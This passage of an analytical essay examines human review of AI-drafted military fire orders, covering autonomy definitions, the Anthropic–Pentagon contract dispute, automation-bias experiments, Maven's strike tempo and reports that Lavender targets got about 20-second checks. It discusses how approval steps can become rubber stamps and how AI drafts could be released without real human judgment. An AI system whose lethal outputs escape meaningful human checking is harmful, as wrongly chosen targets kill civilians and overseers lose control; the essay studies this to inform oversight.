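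Tan also describes a less obvious version, in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and it's uncertain whether the drones may search the area for individual tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation the officer selected. An officer who reviews such a draft needs to know whether approving it would also authorize that search.

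Few people object to automated air defense, though it is plainly autonomous. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Michael Horowitz (2025) cites the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has protected US Navy ships since 1980. An operator normally controls it directly, but can switch it to an automatic mode when more threats arrive than a person can track. In that mode, it engages them without waiting for the operator. Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive in 2023, counts both the commander's authorization and the operator's switch as human judgment.

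The Phalanx works under conditions that favor automation. It defends a small area for a short time, and few other things at sea look like an incoming missile. As a rule of thumb, Horowitz says autonomous weapons are easier to use responsibly where the battlefield is "cleaner". A launcher parked beside a warehouse is a much harder case, so long experience with ship defense does little to justify automatic release there.

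The last case is a reviewer who has approved 500 drafts and never rejected one. Formally, this person is in the loop and the default is intact, but the record alone doesn't show whether they are reviewing carefully. If one draft in 1,000 is wrong and errors are independent, the chance that all 500 are correct is 0.999^500, or about 61 percent, so a careful reviewer could easily have had nothing to reject. If one in 100 is wrong, the chance is below 1 percent, and the reviewer has almost certainly approved a bad strike. Distinguishing these cases requires an independently measured error rate.

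### Whether routine approval makes a system autonomous

Some critics would call that reviewer's system autonomous in practice, whatever the official category. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. A weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it selects and engages targets without further intervention by an operator.
2. An approval counts as an intervention only if the operator might have withheld it because of something about the target.
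3. Under enough time pressure, or after enough good drafts, some operators approve whatever appears on the screen.
4. Nothing about the target would make these operators withhold approval, so their approvals are not interventions.
5. The software and the weapons it directs therefore select and engage targets without intervention, which makes the system autonomous in practice.

The first premise comes from the directive. The third is a factual claim that experiments on over-reliance can partly test, but there are no public data on how often officers reject drafts in a fielded system.

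Most of the disagreement is about the second premise. An officer who approves everything still has to be there. The firing stops if the officer falls asleep, the data link fails, or a commander orders the officer to stop. The directive's definition depends on what a system can do after activation, and this system can't fire by itself, so the argument fails as an interpretation of the directive.

It would also be an awkward rule, because the same software would count as autonomous during a careless night shift and semi-autonomous the next morning. Officials have to classify a weapon before they field it, when nobody knows how its operators will behave.

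The argument is much stronger as a claim about protection. The approval step exists to put a person's judgment between the software's output and the use of force, but a person who clicks automatically exercises no judgment. That approval does not make people near the six wrongly chosen targets in the earlier example any safer.

This argument is most convincing where drafting software has replaced the staff's examination of the target, and weakest where the software only fills in the form afterward. A skeptic could object that the argument would also make a human staff an autonomous weapon, since commanders have always signed some target lists without reading them closely. But when a commander signs a staff's list unread, an analyst and a lawyer have usually examined the targets already. When software drafts the order, the person who approves it may be the first to look at the target.

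### Whether the software is itself a weapon

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS also want to change what is treated as an autonomous weapon, but their concern is software that will soon act without an operator. They say little about operators who approve too readily. They start from the directive's definition, which describes what a system does, not what it is made of. Software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and decides when to strike can select and engage targets just as a drone can. Officials nevertheless apply the definition mainly to the drone, so the software that makes the decision may escape the tests and reviews that the drone has to pass.

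One proposal defines an autonomous weapon system as any agent that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether the agent is inside a munition or is the software that commands one. It cites as support the June memorandum, which treats AI as a stack of technologies and requires that people be able to monitor and correct AI systems.

This definition would clearly cover the draft that releases itself, but not ordinary drafts, because they need an approval. Yet the authors also write that the directive would then cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", a far broader category that could include a program that only ranks targets. If the Pentagon adopted their proposal, it would have to choose between the two versions, and its choice would determine whether software such as Maven needs senior review.

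Bondar and Mande want the US military to experiment with autonomy now, partly because a single small attack drone in Ukraine can take three to six people to operate. However, they are not quite consistent about how close full autonomy is. They state that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, but later say that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

In Just Security, Tan replies that the existing categories are sound and need only an update. Tan says the Pentagon should specify how tightly bounded a target group must be and where AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation fit in those categories. But Tan concedes much of the CSIS point, writing that individual weapons may become parts of a larger connected system and that autonomy may no longer lie mainly in the weapon.

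Tan's best evidence that the categories still work is the Altius, a drone made by the defense company Anduril. It can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator makes the final decision to engage. Tan concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on how a military chooses to use it.

That conclusion also helps critics of routine approval. If strict use can make a capable weapon semi-autonomous, careless use could presumably make a semi-autonomous system autonomous. The directive avoids this problem for weapons with both modes by requiring senior review whichever mode a unit normally uses, unless an exemption applies. The same approach would suit drafting software with an automatic-release setting, because officials can inspect the setting before the software is fielded but can't inspect users' future habits.

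The directive does not require a "human in the loop," and Horowitz's office left the phrase out deliberately. He objects that it suggests continuous supervision, which even ordinary weapons don't have. Once a pilot has launched a radar-guided missile, it guides itself to the target, and nobody thinks the pilot should approve its last turn. Horowitz would rather ask whether an accountable person made an informed decision before the use of force.

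He makes this argument to remove obstacles to autonomous weapons, but it sets a demanding standard for drafts. Judged by the quality of the human decision, some autonomous weapons are under better control than some approved drafts. A captain who switches the Phalanx to automatic during a missile attack may well have made an informed decision, while an officer who approves a draft without reading it is in the loop but has not made one.

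### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon had a contract dispute over the line between supporting a strike and carrying it out. Anthropic let the US military use its language model, Claude, for a wide range of work but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". The Pentagon wanted a clause that allowed all lawful uses. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes in detail what followed.

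On February 24, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause, and the company refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label created under US law to address the risk that an adversary might sabotage sensitive systems.

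Amodei, the company's chief executive, explained the refusal in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He called partially autonomous weapons vital to the defense of democracy and accepted that fully autonomous ones may prove critical too. But he said that today's AI systems are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons and that proper safeguards don't yet exist. He offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable.

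The Pentagon's main argument was about authority. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government, argued that a company can't expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping a private veto over lawful operations, and that elected leaders and the officials who answer to them should decide how to fight. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for either prohibited purpose. On that account, the dispute was about who sets the limit, not about a weapon anyone planned to build.

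Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. A commander could hardly accept that during an attack. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic sought to restrict operational decisions beyond its two prohibitions.

Claude was already helping analysts in Maven with the work that leads up to a strike. Amodei's statement lists intelligence analysis and operational planning among the model's military uses but does not mention targeting. These uses did not break the company's rule as long as people made the decisions to strike.

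However, the contract phrase "lethal autonomous warfare" doesn't by itself make clear whether Claude could help run a weapon that a person supervises and can stop. Amodei described fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely". The directive's category is wider and includes supervised weapons. A fire order drafted by Claude and approved by an officer would be permissible on either reading, even if the officer didn't read it.

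Amodei's concern about reliability also applies to that draft. If a model makes too many mistakes to choose targets by itself, its drafts will contain mistakes too, and the only protection is a person who notices them. Anthropic's limit is therefore defensible only if the approval step works. The court found that the limit was purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means and could not see how the military used the model, so it had no way to check whether the approval step worked. If a unit had started to release Claude's drafts automatically, the company would probably not have known.

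Each side has won in court because the government relied on two different procurement laws. On August 27, 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process and misused one of those laws. The court added that the Pentagon can still choose another supplier.

On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the majority held that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to regard the continued use of Claude in its systems as a national-security risk. Both cases were about speech, procedure and procurement, so neither changed where the parties had left the boundary between supporting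 a strike and autonomous warfare.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

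## What experiments show about over-reliance on machine recommendations

Automation bias means relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, as when a draft labels a fuel truck "launcher" and the duty officer approves it. They make an error of omission when they fail to act because no alert came. For example, an officer may never look for the forty people sleeping in a warehouse if the screen shows no warning about it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) write in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that people can favor a system's output even when other information contradicts it.

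The opposite error is algorithm aversion, or rejecting correct automated advice. People often prefer human judgment after watching an algorithm make a mistake, even if the algorithm outperforms humans on average, according to *Demographic influences on trust in artificial intelligence across cognitive domains*. A duty officer who reacts this way may reject a correct fire order and let a launcher drive off and fire again.

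Agreeing with a machine isn't a bias in itself. Suppose, as an invented example, that the drafts are right 95 percent of the time and an officer's quick judgment is right 80 percent. An officer who always followed that judgment would make four times as many mistakes as one who approved every draft. Review helps only if the officer can tell which drafts are wrong.

### Why people defer

One reason people over-rely on machine recommendations is that it saves effort. To check a draft, the officer has to open the imagery, find out when it was taken and compare it with the map, while approving takes one click. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, quotes the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, who argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to process all the information they have.

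People probably don't over-rely on automation only to save effort. In a laboratory experiment by the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory (USAARL), participants who relied more on automation scored better but did not feel that their workload was lighter. People also defer to AI because they consider it trustworthy, according to *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*. In one of its experiments, participants who had worked with a biased aid kept making the aid's mistakes after the researchers took it away.

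A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited in Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. An officer who has seen 300 good drafts expects the next one to be good too and is usually right, but that is not a good reason to stop checking. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that people are least likely to catch an error when they have several tasks at once or are at the end of a shift.

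The evidence on whether workload increases over-reliance is mixed. Time pressure should increase it, since an officer in a hurry has less opportunity to check a recommendation. But in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment on software that warns of prescribing errors, neither interruptions nor more complex tasks changed the number of automation-bias errors.

Social pressure to accept a machine's recommendation is harder to measure in a laboratory. An officer who rejects a draft may have to explain the decision to a commander who wanted the launcher destroyed, but seldom has to explain an approval. Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College points out that leaders set the norms by which subordinates adopt new technology, so some people who appear to trust a system may only be doing what is expected of them. However, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite research in which people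 blamed harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. That tendency might encourage an officer to hold fire, unless going along with the software feels like the passive choice.

### The West Point experiment

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran one of the few experiments that directly measure how future officers respond to wrong advice. In May 2025 they surveyed 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared their responses with those of 702 members of the public aged 25 or younger with some university education, who had done the same task in an earlier survey.

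Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They looked at the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, they judged ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some features partly or fully hidden.

In most rounds, a supposed team member then offered an identification, and participants could keep or change their first answer. The team member was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and had either undergone extensive testing or was still being tested. The advice was right or wrong at random. In the remaining rounds, participants got no advice and could not change their answer.

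The researchers' main comparison included only the AI advice from the five easier rounds. In the harder rounds, one feature was completely hidden, so nobody could check the answer by looking.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch to correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted rate of following wrong advice, in wrong-advice trials only | 8.3% | 18.2% |

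The 3.9 and 9.0 percent figures understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it. Their denominators match all the easier trials with AI advice, including the roughly half in which the advice was right and participants could not make this error. The last row comes from a statistical model of 870 trials in which the advice was wrong, adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and background in and attitudes toward AI. The 95 percent confidence intervals run from 4.4 to 12.1 percent for the cadets and from 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public, so it is fairly clear that the cadets did better, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

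The figures for algorithm aversion are much harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues define aversion as failing to follow correct advice, and they count participants as following advice only if they switched their answer. The counts imply that this measure of aversion includes people whose first answer already matched the correct advice, so they had nothing to switch to. About 258 of the cadets' trials must have come with correct advice. Of those, 229 count as aversion, and it is hardly plausible that cadets rejected correct advice that often.

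The practice results allow a rough correction. Cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right. If they did equally well in the easier rounds, they started with a wrong answer in about 59 of the 258 trials. They switched in 29, which would mean they rejected correct advice about half the time when they disagreed with it. The public got only 52 percent right in practice, and the same calculation suggests they rejected correct advice about four times in five. The practice rounds had no time limit, so these estimates could be well off, but the near-identical 44 and 45 percent are still poor evidence that the two groups were equally averse. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

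Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, was described as well tested. The comparable public sample barely distinguished between tested and untested advisers. Considering how well an adviser has been tested is sensible in principle, but it couldn't help in this experiment because chance determined whether the advice was right.

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presents the result as an effect of training. The experiment had no group of untrained cadets, and the researchers write that they can't definitively prove that training made the difference. The cadets were 72 percent men, compared with 43 percent of the public sample, which came from nine countries and answered in 2022, before chatbots became common. The cadets also knew more about AI, but neither AI background nor practice accuracy predicted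 who would follow wrong advice in the statistical model. The cadets' results may have differed because of their training, their motivation or the kind of person who attends West Point.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) reported the earlier survey in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, which appeared in a journal in 2024. They gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults in the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom, China and Russia, though only urban adults took part in the last two. They found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. People with a little more knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect leveled off among those with the strongest background. The researchers compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their competence. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the survey's knowledge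 questions correctly, so the study provides little evidence about real experts.

Participants in the aircraft task gave an answer before they saw any advice, whereas a duty officer reviewing a drafted fire order first sees a completed draft, with the target labelled and the weapon chosen, and may never form an independent view. People who have just given an answer have some reason to stick to it, so the experiment may well underestimate how often officers would accept a wrong draft, though nobody has tested this with cadets.

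The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers. Each cadet worked alone for about 12 minutes, with no lives at stake. A real shift lasts hours, and the officer may have a commander waiting and colleagues who have already accepted the target.

### When people cannot check the advice

In the easier aircraft rounds, participants who had doubts could look at the wings again. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) removed that option in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* and got a far worse result.

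In one experiment, 135 participants played a simulated drone mission after researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children. They saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. They gave an answer, heard a humanlike robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

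The robot agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 percent of cases. Their first answers had been right 72.1 percent of the time, but after the robot disagreed, accuracy fell to 53.8 percent, only slightly better than chance. When the robot agreed, participants almost always kept their answer and felt more confident in it, though the random agreement was no evidence that they were right.

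These participants, like the cadets, made their own judgment before getting advice, so the order can't explain why they were so much easier to sway. A more likely reason is that they had only a faint memory to weigh against the robot's opinion. Those who reversed their answer had initially been less confident than those who kept it. The game did not imitate real targeting procedures, and its adviser was a talking robot, so the 58 percent figure is a poor guide to what would happen in a headquarters. The result does suggest that warning people about high stakes won't protect them from over-reliance if they can't check the advice.

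Medical experiments suggest that expertise helps only partly. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews one in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among the most experienced. Sánchez notes that real medical systems make far fewer errors and that no patient depended on these readings, so the experiment shows that experts can be misled but not how often they err in practice.

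Sánchez also suggests that AI helps doctors most when they can easily check its output. A box around a spot on an image shows the doctor where to look, while a written diagnosis takes about as much reasoning to check as to produce. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits the contrast between the aircraft and drone tasks.

The duty officer can check some parts of a drafted fire order quickly, for example by comparing a grid reference with the boundary of a no-fire area. Checking other parts requires new information, such as whether a launcher is a decoy or whether anybody has moved into a warehouse since the last satellite pass. If the experimental findings carry over to targeting, the officer will catch errors more reliably in the parts that are quick to check, but errors in the other parts can be much more dangerous.

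### When the software flags nothing

A missing warning is harder for an officer to question than a wrong label, because the officer sees only a blank space and may assume that a check found no problems.

Sánchez describes a small experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts while researchers tracked their eyes. For cancers that the AI missed, the median share that readers detected fell from 71 percent without the AI to 39 percent with it. The researchers had deliberately chosen examinations on which the AI made many errors, but the readers still missed cancers that they could find unaided, apparently because no prompt directed them to look.

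*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found the same kind of error with simpler software. Participants missed prescribing errors when the software raised no alert, and they acted on alerts that were clinically wrong. Correct alerts, however, greatly reduced prescribing errors. Removing the software would therefore also have caused harm, and the same applies to software that warns of a school near a target.

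Long use of AI may also erode the skill a reviewer needs. Sánchez cites a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who performed colonoscopies. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of procedures. In the three months afterward, they found them in 22.4 percent of the procedures they performed without AI. The study was not a randomized trial, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the drop. Similarly, officers in a fires cell who spend months approving drafts may get worse at working up a target themselves, and so at recognizing a badly prepared one.

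### Officers who distrust the software

The largest experiment with military personnel suggests that they are averse to machine recommendations. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real AI targeting aid. They were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky, who ran the experiment with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that they found no evidence of automation bias. More detailed information about the target closed the gap. It also led to more thoughtful evaluations, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

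Shereshevsky objects that legal scholars often assume officers will rubber-stamp whatever a machine recommends, without evidence that they do. The criticism is fair, and this experiment resembles the duty officer's situation more closely than the aircraft task does. Its result fits poorly with press reports that Israeli operators in Gaza had only seconds to approve each target, though Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think those reports are probably wrong.

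However, people who prefer human recommendations can still miss a machine's mistakes. In a hypothetical example, officers approve 90 percent of bad strikes when a human analyst recommends them and 80 percent when software does. These officers are averse to the software but still approve four of every five bad strikes it recommends. The published summaries describe how approval varied with the source, but not how often participants spotted an error. If better explanations close the gap by raising approval of the software's recommendations, they could raise it for bad strikes as well as good ones.

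American officers' trust in AI is also conditional. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology in a large war against a peer adversary. The descriptions varied at random in nine respects, including the technology's purpose, precision, degree of autonomy and expected civilian casualties. The officers rated their trust after each description, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

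Average trust was 0.68 when humans and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. It was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.47 for those with the highest civilian casualties. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is."

Lushenko takes these answers as evidence against the idea that soldiers defer uncritically. But these are survey answers, and an officer who sincerely professes skepticism may still approve the fortieth draft of the night without checking it. Lushenko acknowledges that the survey could not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. The preference for shared control also creates a problem for drafted orders. Officers say they trust a system more because a human is involved, but the human reviewing a drafted order is the duty officer, who is supposed to doubt the system.

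### Language models and human advisers

Fluent text could make wrong advice more persuasive, but experiments with language models have found that people both ignore good advice and follow bad advice. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors worked through difficult cases. Some had only ordinary reference material, and the others also had GPT-4, a language model from 2023. The median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The doctors evidently failed to use much of what the model could have told them, and the trial did not establish why. Some may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, and others may have asked the wrong questions.

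Another trial tested 44 doctors who had each completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy. Half of them could consult a language model whose suggestions contained serious errors in three of six cases. They reasoned less accurately than the doctors whose model gave unaltered advice. The trial shows that a general course doesn't make people immune to bad advice, but it can't show whether untrained doctors would have done even worse, because every participant had taken the course. Training that exposes people to a system's errors may work better. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), a paper on AI in hiring, cites research in which people who had experienced such errors during training checked the system's output more often afterward.

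Some of this deference is not specific to machines. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, wrong advice attributed to an AI system reduced doctors' accuracy about as much as the same advice attributed to a human expert.

Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, found something similar among participants who had worked with their adviser for much longer. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked in a simulated command center, where either a human or a humanoid robot adviser helped them gather intelligence and validate targets. They then faced a hypothetical choice between the lives of soldiers and civilians. When the adviser recommended minimizing total deaths, even if more civilians would die, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. The adviser then recommended the opposite, and 28 of those 30 changed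 their answer again.

The dilemma had no correct answer, so these changes don't count as automation bias. Also, no group answered again without advice, and some cadets might have reconsidered anyway. But the result suggests that officers could also defer to a draft from a trusted human colleague.

### The Patriot and the Vincennes

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as an enemy radar-homing missile, and the operators accepted the classification and fired. This was an error of commission, in which people act on a machine's incorrect output. But the operators had very little time, the battery lacked its full communications equipment, and the jet's identification signal had probably failed, so they had few ways to find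 out that the classification was wrong.

In July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues use the case in the West Point paper to show that aversion to automation can be as deadly as automation bias. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead.

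"Algorithm aversion" may not quite describe what happened on the Vincennes. Aegis recorded that the airliner was climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending toward the ship. They seem to have misread or misreported the data during a fight with Iranian gunboats, rather than considered the computer's advice and refused it. Still, a rule telling operators to trust the machine less would not have saved the airliner, nor would the opposite rule have saved the Tornado.

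### Why better software may not mean fewer wrong strikes

If a person reviews every draft, the number of wrong orders that a unit fires depends on three things:

wrong orders fired = drafts × share of drafts that are wrong × share of wrong drafts that the reviewer misses

All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Situation | Drafts | Share wrong | Share of wrong drafts missed | Wrong orders fired |
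|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 5% | 20% | 10 |
| Software improves, reviewers stay as alert | 1,000 | 2.5% | 20% | 5 |
| Software improves, misses double | 1,000 | 2.5% | 40% | 10 |
| The same, with twice as many drafts | 2,000 | 2.5% | 40% | 20 |

In the third row, the developers have halved the errors, but people near the targets are no safer. The fourth row accounts for the additional targets a staff can handle with drafting software, which is the software's main attraction.

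The research on constantly accurate aids gives a reason to expect some increase in misses as software improves, but it doesn't show that they would double. A reviewer also can't miss more errors than the software makes. If only 0.5 percent of 1,000 drafts were wrong and the reviewer missed every one, the unit would fire five wrong orders, half as many as at the starting point. Sufficiently accurate software can therefore make up for an inattentive reviewer, but only an independent check would show that it is accurate enough.

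No public study gives the share of wrong drafts that officers miss in a fielded targeting system, and rates from other tasks vary widely. In the starting case, 50 of the 1,000 drafts are wrong. Reviewers who followed wrong advice as often as the West Point cadets would let about four through, and those who followed it as often as comparable members of the public would let through nine. Reviewers who did as badly as the inexperienced radiologists given wrong suggestions would let through about 40. None of these groups was reviewing fire orders, so the range mainly shows that testing the software alone can establish little about the number of wrong strikes.

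The formula leaves out the harm caused by aversion. At the starting point, 950 drafts are correct, and an officer who rejects a tenth of them leaves 95 real targets unstruck, some of which may fire on friendly troops that night. The formula also leaves out launchers the software never flagged, because the officer receives no drafts for them.

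## How much checking fits in the time: counterfire, Gaza and Iran

Even a reviewer able to catch a wrong draft needs time to examine it. In counterfire, that time depends largely on the enemy, because the launcher will soon drive away. In a large bombing campaign, it depends mostly on how many targets commanders want to strike and how many people they assign to review them.

### Two minutes before the launcher moves

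In Ezekannagha's Lieber Institute example, the work before launch takes one to two minutes and the 50-kilometer flight takes another minute. The targeted launcher escapes if it leaves before those two to three minutes have passed.

Ezekannagha doesn't say how much of the time before launch goes to each of validation, airspace clearance, approval and transmission. If two minutes were split equally among these four tasks, the officer would have 30 seconds to approve or reject the draft. The real figure may well be lower, since Ezekannagha identifies validation and airspace coordination as the main limits on speed.

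With a good screen, an officer could probably check these things in 30 seconds:

- whether the location is inside a no-fire area or on the no-strike list
- whether the map shows friendly troops nearby
- how old the radar fix is
- whether the battery is in range and has the proposed rockets
- whether the number of rockets looks unusual for this kind of target

The officer usually couldn't find out:

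- whether the launcher is still there, unless a drone is watching it
- whether it is a decoy
- who is inside the nearby buildings
- whether a school or a friendly unit is missing from the map
- whether a smaller weapon would be enough
- whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive, unless someone has already studied the area

This division is an inference from the nature of the work, because no public study has timed officers on these tasks.

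Software can help by shortening the other steps. Suppose it cuts airspace clearance from 45 seconds to 5. The commander can give the 40 seconds saved to the reviewing officer, who then has 70 seconds instead of 30, or can fire 40 seconds sooner and hit launchers that would have escaped. Firing sooner is reasonable if the next enemy salvo could kill friendly soldiers, but the officer still has only 30 seconds for the review.

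Some of the checking can happen before the enemy fires. Ezekannagha distinguishes reactive counterfire, which responds to a salvo, from proactive counterfire, which attacks artillery before it can engage. A staff that attacks launchers proactively has more time to examine each one. Even for reactive missions, someone could study the industrial district where launchers are likely to appear in advance, so the officer would only have to check what has changed since.

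### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel began their war against Iran on February 28, 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. That is an average of about one target every 86 seconds.

That figure is often taken as the time available to review each target, but it is only the average interval between strikes. The review time depends on how many people work in parallel and how much they did beforehand:

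time per target = reviewers on duty × length of the period ÷ targets to review

The table applies this to 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The staffing and vetting figures are invented.

| Arrangement | Time for each new target | Time for each target vetted earlier |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, all targets new | 86 seconds | – |
| Ten reviewers, all targets new | 14 minutes | – |
| Ten reviewers, 900 targets vetted earlier and not rechecked | 2 hours 24 minutes | None |
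| Ten reviewers, 900 targets vetted earlier and rechecked for 5 minutes each | 1 hour 39 minutes | 5 minutes |

Keeping ten reviewers on duty around the clock takes 30 people working eight-hour shifts, a small number for a major war. So a rate of a thousand strikes a day doesn't by itself show that anyone approved targets in seconds.

It also doesn't show that the review was adequate. If one senior officer also has to review every file, that officer still has an average of 86 seconds per file, however many people work below. An officer who approves the whole list at once may spend even less on each target. The third row allows the most time for each new target because nobody rechecks the 900 old ones, some of which may have changed since they were vetted.

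### Twenty people and two thousand

Supporters of Maven often cite a comparison with the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had required 2,000 in 2003, a figure it takes from Probasco's 2024 study of the corps. In her Lieber Institute article, Ezekannagha instead writes that, during training exercises, the 20-person cell matched the "efficiency" of the Iraq cell. If efficiency meant output per person, the smaller cell would have handled only a hundredth as many targets.

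Suppose CSET's stronger version is right and 20 people did the same amount of work as the old staff. Each of them then handled as many targets as 100 people did before. If the old staff spent ten working hours on a target, the new staff spends six minutes. No examination time is lost if 99 percent of those ten hours went into fetching printouts and retyping coordinates. If one hour went into examining the target, 54 minutes of examination have disappeared or moved to the software.

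Public accounts of the comparison don't break down what the 2,000 people did. A staff of that kind would normally include analysts who measured aim points, weaponeers, lawyers, and people who kept the no-strike list current or assessed the damage afterward. Software can do some of this work well, but then fewer people see the target and have a chance to notice an error.

Some of the drop in staff may also come from leaving people out of the count. A 20-person cell still relies on analysts elsewhere who maintain the intelligence databases, and on engineers who keep the software running. A US fires unit in Qatar, which Ezekannagha quotes, said Maven was "not replacing the Intelligence Analyst's job" but speeding up the process. If so, the comparison should include the analysts' hours.

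The 2003 cell also supported an actual invasion, while the smaller one worked in exercises, where a wrongly chosen target harms no one and nobody comes forward afterward to say the building was a clinic. An exercise can show that 20 people produce targets as fast as 2,000. To show that they catch as many errors, the organizers would have to plant errors in the files and count how many each team found. None of the public accounts reports such a test.

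### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

The best-known claim that reviewers approved targets in seconds comes from Gaza. For *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described software called Lavender that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

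According to these officers, the military had checked a sample and found that Lavender was wrong about 10 percent of the time. Even so, reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorizing a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

At 20 seconds each, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours, and ten people could do it in less than a day. If the error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it were not militants. Being marked did not always mean being struck, so this is not an estimate of wrongful deaths. The reported check would have done little to identify the non-militants. It might have revealed that a woman was carrying a suspect's phone, but not that a male aid worker had the same name as a fighter.

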